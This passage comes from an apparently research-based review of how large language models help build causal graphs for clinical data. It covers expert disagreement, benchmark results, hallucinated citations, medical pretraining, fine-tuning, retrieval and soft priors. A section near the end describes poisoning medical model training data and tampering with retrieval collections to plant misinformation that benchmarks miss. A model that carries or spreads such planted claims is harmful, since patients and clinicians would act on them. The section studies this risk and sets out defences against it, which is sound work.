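Disagreement extends beyond rare diseases. Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios*, asked two models 99 questions about eight common blood tests, including HbA1c, LDL cholesterol and creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Four medically trained experts judged whether each answer was correct. The models were OpenAI's o1 and a small version of Llama 3.2, so the results don't describe current systems.

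The experts judged 66 answers to each of three types of question. They split two against two on 13 answers about whether a factor goes with a higher or lower test result, and on nine about what would have happened if a patient's past had been different. A majority accepted 60 of the 66 answers about the effect of a change, such as quitting smoking.

Even an answer that experts accept can depend on details of the case. One question was how a 61-year-old woman's HbA1c would change seven months after she quit smoking. Both models answered that it would fall because her body would respond better to insulin. But many people gain weight after quitting, which would push HbA1c up.

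If experts split evenly on whether an arrow belongs in a graph, its absence from one expert's graph doesn't make it a hallucination. Disagreement therefore makes errors harder to identify, but it can also make a model look worse than it is, as may have happened with the Alzheimer's graph that Srivastava and colleagues used.

### GPT-5.2 on the pregnancy data

A later study shows how much can depend on the reference graph. In *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals*, Komarasamy, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B on the same pregnancy dataset and on Alarm, the published 37-variable graph about patient monitoring. The table shows the average results when each model drew the whole graph without using the data.

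| Graph and model | Recall | Precision | Structural Hamming distance | Structural intervention distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy, GPT-5.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 29.2 | 8.8 |
| Pregnancy, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 26.8 | 47.4 |
| Alarm, GPT-5.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 48.2 | 205.7 |
| Alarm, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 74.4 | 322.0 |

Structural intervention distance counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the graph would lead an analyst to a wrong conclusion about an intervention. GPT-5.2's pregnancy graph was wrong for an average of 8.8 of 156 pairs (about 6%), while Llama's was wrong for about 30%. Llama still had the lower structural Hamming distance because it drew fewer extra arrows.

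The intervention distance is zero for any loop-free graph that contains every true arrow, even if it also contains false ones, because extra arrows only make the analyst adjust for more variables than necessary. GPT-5.2's good result therefore shows that it missed very few true arrows, but some of the arrows it drew may still be false. The researchers also helped it with direction by telling it which arrows were impossible given the order of events.

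About half of GPT-5.2's arrows were absent from the reference, but the reference is probably incomplete, so that share probably overstates how much the model hallucinated. The researchers' full method, which has GPT-5.2 propose graphs repeatedly and uses the data to score them, recovered all 31 reference arrows and proposed 30 more. Their obstetrics expert rated these 30 against current medical consensus and judged 26 established and four plausible. If the 26 are correct, the precision of that graph rises from 31/61 (0.51) to 57/61 (0.93).

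This rating was less strict than a blind review because the expert saw arrows that the method had already proposed, each with a statistic from the data. Some of the accepted arrows may also be indirect effects. Komarasamy and colleagues explain the arrows from age and BMI to preterm birth partly through gestational diabetes and pre-eclampsia, which are both already in the graph. The direct arrows are right only if age and BMI also affect preterm birth in some other way.

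On Alarm, GPT-5.2 found only 60% of the true arrows, even though the graph has been public for decades and the model could have memorised parts of it. This fits the argument that specialised subjects are harder, but Alarm also has almost three times as many variables. Pregnancy complications are a medical speciality too, and GPT-5.2 missed almost nothing there, so a specialised subject doesn't by itself make a model unreliable.

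The newest model in these tests, GPT-5.2, dates from 2025, so the tests can't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Careful design is still necessary with a recent model. In *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026), researchers had GPT-5-mini draw graphs for individual hospital patients. They needed substantial engineering to get reliable results, including prompts in several stages and checks on the finished graph.

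### Who notices a mistake

Mathur and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. They expect clinicians under pressure to miss some confidently worded errors, but did not test how many. Users may plausibly overlook more mistakes in specialised fields, since a cardiologist can judge a claim about blood pressure more easily than one about children on ECMO, but this idea is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

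Checking a model's causal graphs can take a lot of work, even on a well-known subject. In *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, Aziz and Brookhart (2025) had GPT-4o and o1 draw graphs for a hypothetical study of whether statins prevent cardiovascular disease. They chose statins because they have been studied extensively. They ran four prompts on GPT-4o and one on o1, three times each, which produced 15 graphs.

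The two researchers checked each graph for seven factors from a standard risk score: age, sex, race, cholesterol, high blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. Seven of the graphs included six of the factors, and none included race. All three of o1's graphs also left out cholesterol, which statins lower. This would be a serious omission, because people with high cholesterol are more likely both to receive statins and to develop heart disease.

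These errors in choosing variables can't occur in the same way when a screening dataset has already fixed the variables. But a model that omits race or cholesterol here might also fail to identify an important variable that a screening dataset lacks.

One graph contained a loop, with arrows running both ways between statin use and cholesterol. Both effects are real, since high cholesterol leads doctors to prescribe statins and statins then lower it. The graph was wrong because it didn't separate cholesterol before treatment from cholesterol afterwards. A reader who knew only that each effect was real could easily accept the graph.

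The citations were worse. Using the prompt with one worked example, GPT-4o cited 31 sources over three runs, and 6 of them did not exist. In one of o1's runs, only two of six citations were both real and correct. Aziz and Brookhart found these errors by looking up the titles and abstracts, and someone who read only the explanation would have had little reason to suspect them.

Rarity alone may not explain the invented citations. Published articles usually appear in many places, so few of them should occur only once in a model's training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database. Repetition therefore doesn't always protect against hallucination, even in a subject as well covered as statins.

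A user without the relevant expertise might ask another model to check the first one. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich, 2025) did this with GPT-4o and Claude for a dataset on sleep and lifestyle. The second model confirmed 10 of the 12 relations the first had proposed. But the two models may make the same mistakes, and the second saw the first's proposals before judging them, so their agreement doesn't show how many of the 10 are correct.

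### Which screening questions are specialised

Whether a question is specialised depends on the knowledge needed to answer it as well as the variables it names. A screening question can reasonably be considered specialised if few studies address the relation directly, or if the answer depends on a local definition, a treatment or a particular population.

| Screening question | What the answer requires | Specialised? |
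|---|---|---|
| Does HbA1c affect age? | The meaning of "age" | No |
| Does BMI affect systolic pressure? | General medical knowledge | No |
| Does age affect diastolic pressure? | General knowledge, including the fall in later life | No, but easy to get wrong |
| Does age affect recorded LDL? | How many people take statins, and from what age | Yes, if many people are treated |
| Does age affect estimated kidney function? | The formula behind the estimate | Partly |
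| Does a particular drug affect HbA1c in people with a rare condition? | Studies of that drug in those patients | Yes |
| Does menopause affect diastolic pressure in a small, isolated population? | Studies of that population | Yes |

Most of the 42 questions in Takayama and colleagues' dataset are relatively easy because they concern age, BMI, blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar, which are among the most studied measurements in medicine. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a language model would perform with less familiar variables.

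Kidney markers carry an intermediate risk. Creatinine is a routine test with a large literature, but its level depends on muscle mass as well as kidney function. Laboratories often report an estimated filtration rate instead, which they calculate from creatinine, age and sex. An arrow from age to that estimate therefore partly reflects the formula, and a model without information about which formula the laboratory used might attribute the whole effect to ageing of the kidneys.

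Documentation of drug effects varies just as widely. The effect of statins on LDL is well documented, but few texts will discuss how a newer drug affects a particular test result in older patients who also take several other drugs. A large general literature can also be misleading when a dataset comes from an unusual group. For example, most studies of blood pressure and menopause do not cover people like the Tsimane.

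A language model can also get familiar questions wrong. Age and diastolic pressure are as well documented as any pair in the screening data, yet GPT-4's answer to the question-only prompt ruled out an effect.

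## Medical training, fine-tuning and retrieval as remedies

Takayama and colleagues suggest three ways to supply knowledge that a language model lacks in specialised fields such as medicine: choosing a model pretrained on texts from the field, fine-tuning a model, and retrieving documents to include in its input before it answers. They tested none of these. Each could reduce some errors but leave others.

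| Remedy | What it changes | Errors it could reduce | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain pretraining | The model's weights, using a large body of medical text | Ignorance of relations that are rare in general text | Misread codes and unusual populations |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights, using a small set of chosen examples | Unstable or badly structured answers | Facts the model never learned |
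| Retrieval | The prompt | Missing or outdated facts | Errors in the documents, or in how the model reads them |

### More medical text

Developers usually build a domain-pretrained model by continuing a general model's pretraining with medical articles and guidelines. A relation that is very rare in general text can be fairly common in these sources. Feng and colleagues' experiment with invented words showed that repetition improves causal answers, so this training should help most with relations that were rare in the general model's training data. But that data may already have included the same articles, in which case the extra training mostly repeats them.

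In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from. The two models in each pair differed only in the medical training. Earlier comparisons had often used the same prompt for every model, which can favour one of them, so Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model. They counted a difference as real only if its 95% bootstrap interval excluded zero.

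| Questions | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three worked examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge, no worked examples, only answer letters allowed | 16.9% | 68.5% | 14.6% |
| Clinical notes, no worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three worked examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

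The results on medical knowledge cover seven of the ten models, since the other three had already been trained on the test datasets. Some of the losses probably reflect badly formed answers, because the share of losses fell from 34.8% to 14.6% when the researchers allowed only the answer letters. Medical training made no clear difference about two thirds of the time in that setting, which is the closest to Takayama and colleagues' yes-or-no step.

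The gains on clinical notes are also hard to attribute to medical knowledge. Two models, Clinical-Camel-70B and Med42-v1-70B, beat their common base model on most note datasets when given no worked examples. But the base model had not been trained to follow instructions, and the medical training of both models included conversations, so they may have improved mainly because they learned to answer questions.

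### Medical models against newer general ones

Jeong and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and some later medical models have done better. *Medmarks* (2026) compared six recent medical models with their general counterparts and found gains on most of its datasets. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, a family of medical models from Google. Its 4-billion-parameter version scored 64.1% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while the general model Gemma 3 of the same size scored 52.4%. On college biology, however, MedGemma scored 70.8% and Gemma 3 scored 77.8%. Further training can make a model lose some of its earlier knowledge, which may have happened here.

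A medically trained model can outperform its base model and still trail the best general models. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 86.2% on MedQA, while DeepSeek-R1, a general model about 25 times its size, scored 91.0%. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), proprietary general models such as GPT-5.2 did best, followed by open general models and then specialised medical models. All the models did worse in niche surgical fields than in common specialities, and even the best often failed to ask for missing information before giving advice. A model with the same weakness might judge the effect of age on LDL without asking how many people take statins.

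General models also ranked highest in a field with its own terminology. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) ranked models and physicians on real cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average rank, 4.34, followed by GPT-5 at 4.83. The physicians averaged 13.18, and three models specialised in Chinese medicine or Chinese-language medicine came last. Two of these, HuaTuo and HuatuoGPT-2, date from 2023, and their age and size could explain much of the gap.

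In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma-27B often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The paper cautions that this comparison can't show that medical training is ineffective, because the models also differed in generation and scale.

These tests suggest that medical training can improve a given model, but a newer or larger general model usually outperforms it. GPT-5.2, the newest general model named in them, dates from 2025, and general models have improved since. A medical model therefore has no clear advantage over the leading general models of late 2026. *Medmarks* suggests that further medical training would improve the best general models too. This is plausible, but it differs from choosing an existing medical model.

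Exam scores don't measure hallucination directly. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* and found that the median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones. *MedVH* similarly found that, among models that take images as well as text, those fine-tuned on small medical datasets hallucinated more than general models, even though they did better on standard medical tasks. A high exam score is therefore a poor reason to trust a model's explanation of a causal effect.

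A medical model's strengths can also be narrow. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and did especially well on multiple-choice recall questions. It scored 81.7% on writing management plans and 87.7% on sequences of related questions, where the top general models reached about 96%. A model can supply a well-documented causal relation from recall, but it must combine facts to infer an undocumented one.

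A medical model might still be useful for abstention. In *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a test on long patient histories, MedGemma-27B had the best overall score among the medical models, mainly because it was good at declining trick questions. It was weak at combining evidence from several hospital admissions. In a causal graph, a model that abstains leaves the arrow unknown, which is much safer than guessing. But Lingshu-32B, another medical model in the test, failed at abstaining, so medical training doesn't reliably teach it.

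None of these tests involves producing a causal graph. The closest comparison is in Mathur and colleagues' study, which included both Llama and OpenBioLLM, a medical model built on Llama 3. In both fields, OpenBioLLM's share of wrong arrows was less than four percentage points below Llama's. The two models may differ in ways other than medical training, and two graphs are a small test, but medical training seems to have made very little difference.

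Hospitals sometimes prefer a small medical model because they can run it on their own computers and keep patient data private. That reason is weaker here because the question-only prompt contains only descriptions of the variables, and the statistical prompts add only summary results. A hospital could therefore use a leading general model without sending it any individual patient's data.

### Teaching facts and teaching a way of answering

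Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining. Developers usually give the model pairs of questions and good answers, then adjust its weights to make those answers more likely. The pairs can contain facts that are new to the model or show it how to use facts it already has, and these two uses carry different risks.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by whether a model already knew them, then varied the share of new facts in the fine-tuning data. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number learned. Stopping the training early reduced the harm, but then the model had learned few of the new facts.

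One explanation is that such training teaches a model to state things it has no basis for. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on a thousand firm "yes" or "no" answers about rare drugs, most of them new to the model. The model may learn some of the facts, but it may also learn to answer questions about rare drugs firmly. If it then gave a "yes" with a probability of 0.97 for a drug that wasn't in the training data, that answer would force a baseless arrow into the graph.

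Teaching the model how to answer is more promising for the errors in the screening test. Takayama and colleagues suggest fine-tuning GPT-4 on instruction-response pairs to make its explanations more consistent. The example responses could separate direct from indirect effects, specify the period and population, and leave a question open when the evidence is unclear. This might help with GPT-4's firm and contradictory answers about systolic and diastolic pressure, because the model had the relevant knowledge of physiology but the question was underspecified.

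Takayama and colleagues note that writing such training data costs much more than putting a few examples in the prompt. They also say that only fully open models allow this kind of fine-tuning. Some providers have since offered it for closed models, but someone with medical and statistical knowledge still has to write or check each training example.

A fine-tuned model can also learn the wording of its training examples instead of how to infer causation. Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* Each question states which variables are correlated or independent and asks whether a causal claim follows. Models did little better than chance before fine-tuning and much better afterwards, but the fine-tuned models did worse when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for causal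 judgements should therefore test it on variables and phrasings that weren't in the training data.

Training a model to write good explanations doesn't guarantee that its conclusions follow from them. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) reviews research on how medical language models reason. In one of the studies it covers, clinicians found cases where DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported one option but its final answer was another. GPT-4 did something similar when it called the effect of age on HbA1c plausible and then rejected it. The review also describes Med-R1, a model for medical images that was more accurate when trained to answer without writing out its reasoning.

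Fine-tuning also changes the probabilities that Takayama and colleagues use to fill in the prior knowledge matrix. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model was well calibrated on a set of exam questions after pretraining and less so after further training. A researcher who fine-tunes a model would have to recheck how often its answers with probabilities above 0.95 are right, even if its explanations have improved.

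### Learning from experts' corrections

Takayama and colleagues also propose collecting the changes that experts make to causal graphs and using them to train the model. They compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, and hope that it would teach a model to recognise the faulty parts of a graph. Sim and Chen describe the usual procedure, which could be adapted to causal graphs as follows:

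1. Show experts several answers to the same causal question, or a graph before and after correction, and record which they prefer.
2. Train a second, smaller model to predict these preferences as a score.
3. Have the language model answer many causal questions, and adjust its weights so that answers with high scores become more likely.

Expert corrections contain less information than they seem to. If an expert changes three of the 42 possible arrows in a screening graph, the other 39 may be correct, or the expert may have overlooked them. Experts who review a list of proposed arrows, as in the gestational diabetes study, also catch invented effects more easily than missing ones. A model trained on such corrections might mostly learn to propose fewer arrows.

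A correction is also hard to generalise without a reason. If the record shows only that the specialists in that study deleted the arrow from having had a large baby to diabetes, the model may just learn a fact about large babies. Including their reason could teach it to check whether an apparent cause might be an early sign of the disease.

Sim and Chen report that scoring each step of the reasoning has worked better than scoring only the final answer, particularly on difficult mathematics. For causal graphs, experts would have to mark the false statement in each explanation as well as the wrong arrow. This is slow, and Sim and Chen note that detailed records of medical reasoning are scarce and expensive.

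Experts also disagree. Srivastava and colleagues' Alzheimer's graph kept every arrow that at least two of five experts supported, so some of its arrows may have had three experts against them. A model trained on one expert's corrections would learn that expert's opinions, and it would look accurate if tested against the same expert's graph. The training and test graphs should therefore come from different people.

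### How retrieval works

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds text to the prompt. A typical system works in four steps:

1. Divide a collection of documents into short passages.
2. Convert each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. Convert the question in the same way and calculate its similarity to each passage.
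4. Put the most similar passages into the prompt and ask the model to answer.

The usual measure in step 3 is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, it is (a · b)/(‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether either is true. For example, "HbA1c rises with age" and "HbA1c does not rise with age" are both close matches for a question about age and HbA1c.

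Retrieval is the most direct remedy for missing knowledge because the relevant fact only has to be in the document collection, however rare it is elsewhere. The collection can also include documents about the dataset itself, which provide information that general medical training cannot. For example, a laboratory's note on how it estimates kidney function would show that age is part of the formula.

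Takayama and colleagues also expect explanations to vary less in tone if they all draw on the same limited set of passages, which could prevent jumps like the one from 0.0493 to 0.9833. But a misleading passage would then make every explanation wrong in the same way, and asking the question again would not reveal the problem.

Kim and colleagues found that adding search results to the prompt can reduce medical hallucinations, although a substantial number remain. The search results helped less when a model had trouble reconciling them with what it had learned in training. Without search results, the newest models they tested already hallucinated less than the older ones, so they had less room to improve.

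### Retrieved text that contained the answers

Sng and colleagues tested retrieval directly on causal judgements, using the same 18 edges and the same measure of contradictions as in their survey. They described a supposed true graph in text, with a sentence for each edge such as "primary care physicians rate strongly affects life expectancy", then repeated the questions with this text available to the models.

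| Model | Contradictions without retrieval | Contradictions with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4 | 27.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.8% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0% | 5.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.6% | 27.8% |

Sng and colleagues report that the average fell from 50% to 13.9%. The six figures in the last column average 11.1%, so the improvement was slightly larger than they state.

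But the retrieved text contained the answers, so the experiment shows only that most of the models could find a sentence about a pair of variables and rate the pair consistently with it. Even this isn't guaranteed, since Llama 3 8B still contradicted itself on 5 of the 18 edges. In practice, nobody has a list of the true arrows, and with such a list they could build the graph without a language model.

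The result also gives no evidence of accuracy, because the measure counts only contradictions. Sng and colleagues seem to have taken the sentences from the PC algorithm's graph, which the models were supposed to check, so the text would have repeated any wrong arrow in that graph. They disclose the simulation and say they wanted to test whether good data could help, not to build the true graph.

### Debate as an alternative

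Good documents are often unavailable, so Sng and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need them. Two models debated each edge between two variables, A and B, and a third model, the arbiter, read both responses and gave the final ratings. To make sure the debaters disagreed, the researchers gave one text saying that A strongly affects B but not the reverse, and gave the other text saying the opposite. The arbiter received no extra text.

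| Argues that A affects B | Argues that B affects A | Arbiter | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | GPT-4 | Gemini | 11.1% |
| GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini | 5.6% |
| Gemini | Claude | GPT-4 | 16.7% |
| Claude | Gemini | GPT-4 | 16.7% |

The debates' average of 12.5% can't be fairly compared with the 13.9% reported for retrieval, because the retrieval average includes the two weakest models and the debates don't. Sng and colleagues describe the debate as slightly better, but Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini each scored 5.6% with retrieval, which only one of the four debates matched. The differences between debates are also tiny. Swapping Claude and GPT-4 changed the result by a single edge.

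The debates reduced contradictions below the arbiters' own rate of 27.8%. One reason may be that each debater argued for a clear direction, which made it easier for the arbiter to choose one and stick to it. That would make the ratings more consistent even if neither variable affected the other. For instance, if age raises both BMI and blood pressure, a debate between "BMI causes blood pressure" and "blood pressure causes BMI" leaves out the possibility that age explains the whole correlation.

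In ordinary use, the researchers would let the debaters take their own positions. The debaters would then often agree, including on errors learned from the same texts.

### Retrieving medical knowledge to read patient descriptions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DKCD*, used real medical knowledge for retrieval, but for a different task. Their data are written descriptions of patients, so a language model first has to decide which variables the text contains and what value each patient has. The retrieved knowledge comes from a knowledge graph, a database of short statements that link two medical concepts. The method works as follows:

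1. A language model reads some of the descriptions and lists the factors they mention, such as smoking or BMI.
2. The system finds these factors in the knowledge graph, collects the statements around them and keeps the ones closest in meaning.
3. With these statements in the prompt, the model infers factors that the text only implies. Abnormal kidney tests, for example, suggest kidney disease.
4. The model also writes "causal clues", which are suggestions about which factor affects which.
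5. Using the clues as a reference, the model scores every factor for every patient as 1, 0 or −1.
6. A statistical algorithm called FCI (Fast Causal Inference), which allows for hidden confounders, draws the causal graph from the scores.

The retrieved knowledge therefore affects the graph through the choice of variables and the patients' scores, but never forces or forbids an arrow. A hallucinated clue could still cause errors at step 5. The model might score a patient as having kidney disease partly because of a clue that diabetes causes it, and the data would then seem to confirm the clue.

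Li and colleagues tested the method on 400 descriptions of diabetes patients and 400 of respiratory patients. The table gives the average distance from the reference graph over three runs with GPT-4o, using a version of the structural Hamming distance that also accounts for missing or extra variables. COAT, an earlier method, uses a language model to extract the factors without a medical knowledge graph.

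| Method | Diabetes | Respiratory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o draws the graph alone | 36.7 | 20.0 |
| COAT | 30.7 | 27.0 |
| DKCD | 25.3 | 16.7 |
| DKCD without causal clues | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| DKCD without inferred factors | 26.7 | 22.3 |
| DKCD without either | 34.0 | 25.3 |

DKCD came closest to the reference on both datasets, and much of the gain came from finding the right variables. On the diabetes data, its F1 score for identifying factors was 0.77, compared with 0.41 for COAT. Removing only the retrieved causal clues increased the distance from the reference by 1.3 on one dataset and 0.3 on the other. These increases are smaller than the variation between runs, so there is little evidence that the clues by themselves improved the arrows.

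The connections between factors were still often wrong. On the diabetes data with GPT-4o, DKCD found 33% of the true connections, compared with 18% for COAT, but only 50% of the connections DKCD drew were true, compared with 65% for COAT. DKCD's advantage also depended on the language model. With Grok-3 on the same data, a simpler variant of COAT did better, with a distance of 27.0 compared with 30.3 for DKCD.

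The datasets are easier to analyze than real records. Li and colleagues first drew the reference graph, generated patient values from it, and used only data from which FCI could recover the graph. A language model then turned the values into descriptions, with instructions to include hints about the implied factors. With real patients, FCI may not recover the correct graph, and the notes may not contain such hints.

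The generated descriptions contain errors of their own. The published diabetes example describes a woman with "long-standing diabetes" and later states that she has no diabetes. It also suggests that she may be obese, although her BMI of 24 is normal. A model scoring this text receives contradictory statements, and retrieved medical knowledge can't establish which one is true of the patient.

The respiratory test also has a problem similar to that of Sng and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o build the respiratory knowledge graph from five publications, including the 1988 paper that introduced the reference graph's structure, so the retrieved statements may have included some of the answers. That structure is also the Asia benchmark, which GPT-4 could reproduce completely from its name and variables in Srivastava and colleagues' test. The diabetes knowledge graph came from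 a separate annotated dataset, so the diabetes result is better evidence that retrieval helped.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may still hallucinate factors and clues. They plan to add consistency checks and to test the method on real clinical text.

### Why a real paper can still mislead

The retrieved passages would probably come from medical papers, most of which report associations. For example, a paper might find that people with high HbA1c tend to have high blood pressure. That passage is relevant to both "does HbA1c affect blood pressure?" and "does blood pressure affect HbA1c?", but it answers neither, because excess weight could raise both measurements. If the model treats "associated with" as "affects", it will answer "yes" to both questions and cite a real paper each time.

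The best source depends on the variable. A randomised trial of a weight-loss programme can support an arrow from BMI to blood pressure, because participants were assigned to the programme at random. No trial can assign people an age, so evidence for the effects of age has to come from observational studies, including those that follow the same people for years. A retrieval system that ranks passages only by similarity doesn't take study design into account.

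Papers also conflict, and a short list of results can hide this. In a hypothetical example, 12 of 20 studies found an effect and 8 did not. If the system retrieves three of them at random, all three will agree 24% of the time, and the retrieved text will show no sign of a dispute. In about a fifth of those cases, all three will report no effect, which is the minority result. Retrieving more passages makes a one-sided sample less likely, as long as they don't all cite the same original study.

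A finding can also be true but apply to people unlike those in the screening data. Diastolic pressure tends to rise until middle age and fall later, so a paper on young adults and a paper on the very old could correctly report opposite trends. The screening data cover working-age adults, so the prompt should state their age range and the passages should come from studies of similar people. Findings about LDL likewise depend on whether the people studied were taking medication.

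Retrieval can also correct an explanation without changing the arrow. GPT-4 attributed the effect of age on HbA1c largely to lower insulin sensitivity and a weaker pancreas. But a study by Dubowitz and colleagues (2014), which Takayama and colleagues cite for this effect, found that HbA1c rises with age "independently of glucose levels and insulin resistance". If that is right, the arrow from age to HbA1c stays, but a reader who relied on GPT-4's explanation would expect better blood sugar control to remove an effect that may have another cause.

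Researchers can reduce these problems by asking the model to quote the passage behind each answer and to state the study's design and population. If no passage addresses the direction of the effect, the model should answer "unknown". An expert can check a quotation against the original in seconds, whereas checking GPT-4's unsupported explanations requires a literature search. The quotations still need checking because a model can misquote a document that is in its prompt.

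Retrieval can also make errors cluster, because one outdated review of HbA1c could appear in the prompts for every question about that variable. The model's answers would agree with each other and all have a citation.

### Tampering with medical sources

All three remedies make the causal graph depend on a body of medical text, which someone could alter deliberately. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) tested this risk by replacing a very small fraction of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical statements, but did as well on the usual medical benchmarks as models trained on the unaltered text.

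A good exam score therefore can't show that a medical model's training data were sound. This is a particular concern for a model from an unfamiliar developer, since users rarely have access to the training text. In a causal graph, a single false claim about a drug or test could cause harm, and a benchmark is unlikely to include a question about that claim. Alber and colleagues found that comparing a model's statements with a medical knowledge graph caught most of the harmful ones. That check works only if the knowledge graph is reliable, and it is least useful for relations too new or too rare to be in it.

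An attacker can tamper with a retrieval collection without training the model. A false document can affect an answer as soon as the system retrieves it, and outsiders have many opportunities to supply one when the system searches the open web. Errors can also enter without tampering, for example when a journal retracts a paper but copies of it remain online.

People can inspect and repair a retrieval system. A hospital can restrict it to a fixed collection from known publishers, control who may change that collection, check it regularly for retractions, and save the passages used for each causal judgement. If a document turns out to be false, the hospital can delete it, find every arrow that relied on it, and ask the model about those arrows again. Removing a false claim from a model's weights is much harder, and nobody can list the judgements it has influenced.

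## Limiting the damage with data, soft priors and expert review

Better training and better documents reduce wrong answers but don't eliminate them. Researchers can also limit the damage each wrong answer does to the graph.

### Rules that need no language model

Nothing measured at a screening visit can affect a person's age, so an analyst can forbid the six arrows into age in the prior knowledge matrix. In DirectLiNGAM, this places age first and reduces the number of possible causal orders from 5,040 to 720. It also guarantees a graph with no arrows into age, which was the clearest success of Takayama and colleagues' screening test. GPT-4 rejected these arrows in every setting of their Simulation A, but an analyst could have ruled them out without a language model.

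Other rules follow from dates and formulas. A measurement from 2025 can't affect one from 2020, which helps when people attend screening more than once. If a laboratory calculates estimated kidney function from creatinine, age and sex, the arrows from those three variables to the estimate are certain. A hospital can check these rules against its own documentation.

The age rule still leaves 36 of the 42 screening questions open, and a language model could be useful for those. A fair test would compare runs with and without the model under the same rules. Takayama and colleagues don't report one, but Komarasamy and colleagues did something close to it with their pregnancy data. They gave PC and FCI the same list of impossible arrows that they gave GPT-5.2, and the two algorithms' scores did not change. An analyst would misjudge 83 of the 156 ordered pairs of variables using PC's graph and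 79 using FCI's. Using the graphs that GPT-5.2 drew without the data, the analyst would misjudge an average of 8.8.

The model therefore contributed much more than the rules did. PC had found only about a tenth of the true arrows, and forbidding arrows can't add the missing ones. In the screening subsample, DirectLiNGAM's most obvious problem was arrows pointing the wrong way, which a rule about order can correct.

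### How a soft prior works

Takayama and colleagues' matrix turns a probability of 0.95 into a forced arrow, as if the answer were certain. A soft prior keeps the probability as a weight that the data can overrule. Shan and Zhou (2026), in *PRCD-MAP*, also rescale each probability according to how far the data support the source it came from. Their formula is

P̂ = σ(τ × logit(P)).

P is the model's probability for an arrow, and τ is the trust in that probability. The logit is ln(P/(1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds, and σ turns the result back into a probability. The formula raises the odds to the power τ. For example, a probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. A trust of 0.5 reduces these to √19, or about 4.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.81.

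The method then multiplies the usual penalty on the arrow by 1.5 − P̂, where P̂ is the rescaled probability, and keeps this multiplier between 0.1 and 1.5.

| Trust | 0.95 becomes | Penalty multiplier | 0.05 becomes | Penalty multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When trust is 0, every arrow has the same penalty, so the model's answers have no effect. Setting trust above 1 makes the probabilities more extreme.

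In a simple case with one possible cause, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the estimated strength and removes the arrow if nothing is left. Suppose the usual amount is 0.10. An arrow with an estimated strength of 0.08 would normally disappear, but with a multiplier of 0.55 the method subtracts only 0.055 and keeps it. An arrow with a strength of 0.30 survives even with a multiplier of 1.45. The prior therefore matters most for weak effects. (The full method also has a second penalty, on squared strengths, which similarly favours arrows that the model considers likely.)

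To learn the trust, Shan and Zhou alternate between fitting the graph with the current penalties and adjusting the trust so that the rescaled probabilities better match the strengths of the fitted arrows. Trust rises if the arrows with high prior probabilities turn out to be strong, and falls towards zero otherwise. A small neural network can set a separate trust for each arrow, partly from the prior probabilities and fitted strengths of arrows that share its cause or its effect. A language model that is reliable on blood pressure but not on cholesterol could then have more influence on the blood pressure arrows.

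This comparison depends on the fitted graph being roughly right. With 1,000 screening records, DirectLiNGAM drew HbA1c → age and missed age → HbA1c. If a fitted graph contained the same errors, the method would rate a language model as less reliable even though it had answered both questions correctly.

### What learned trust achieved

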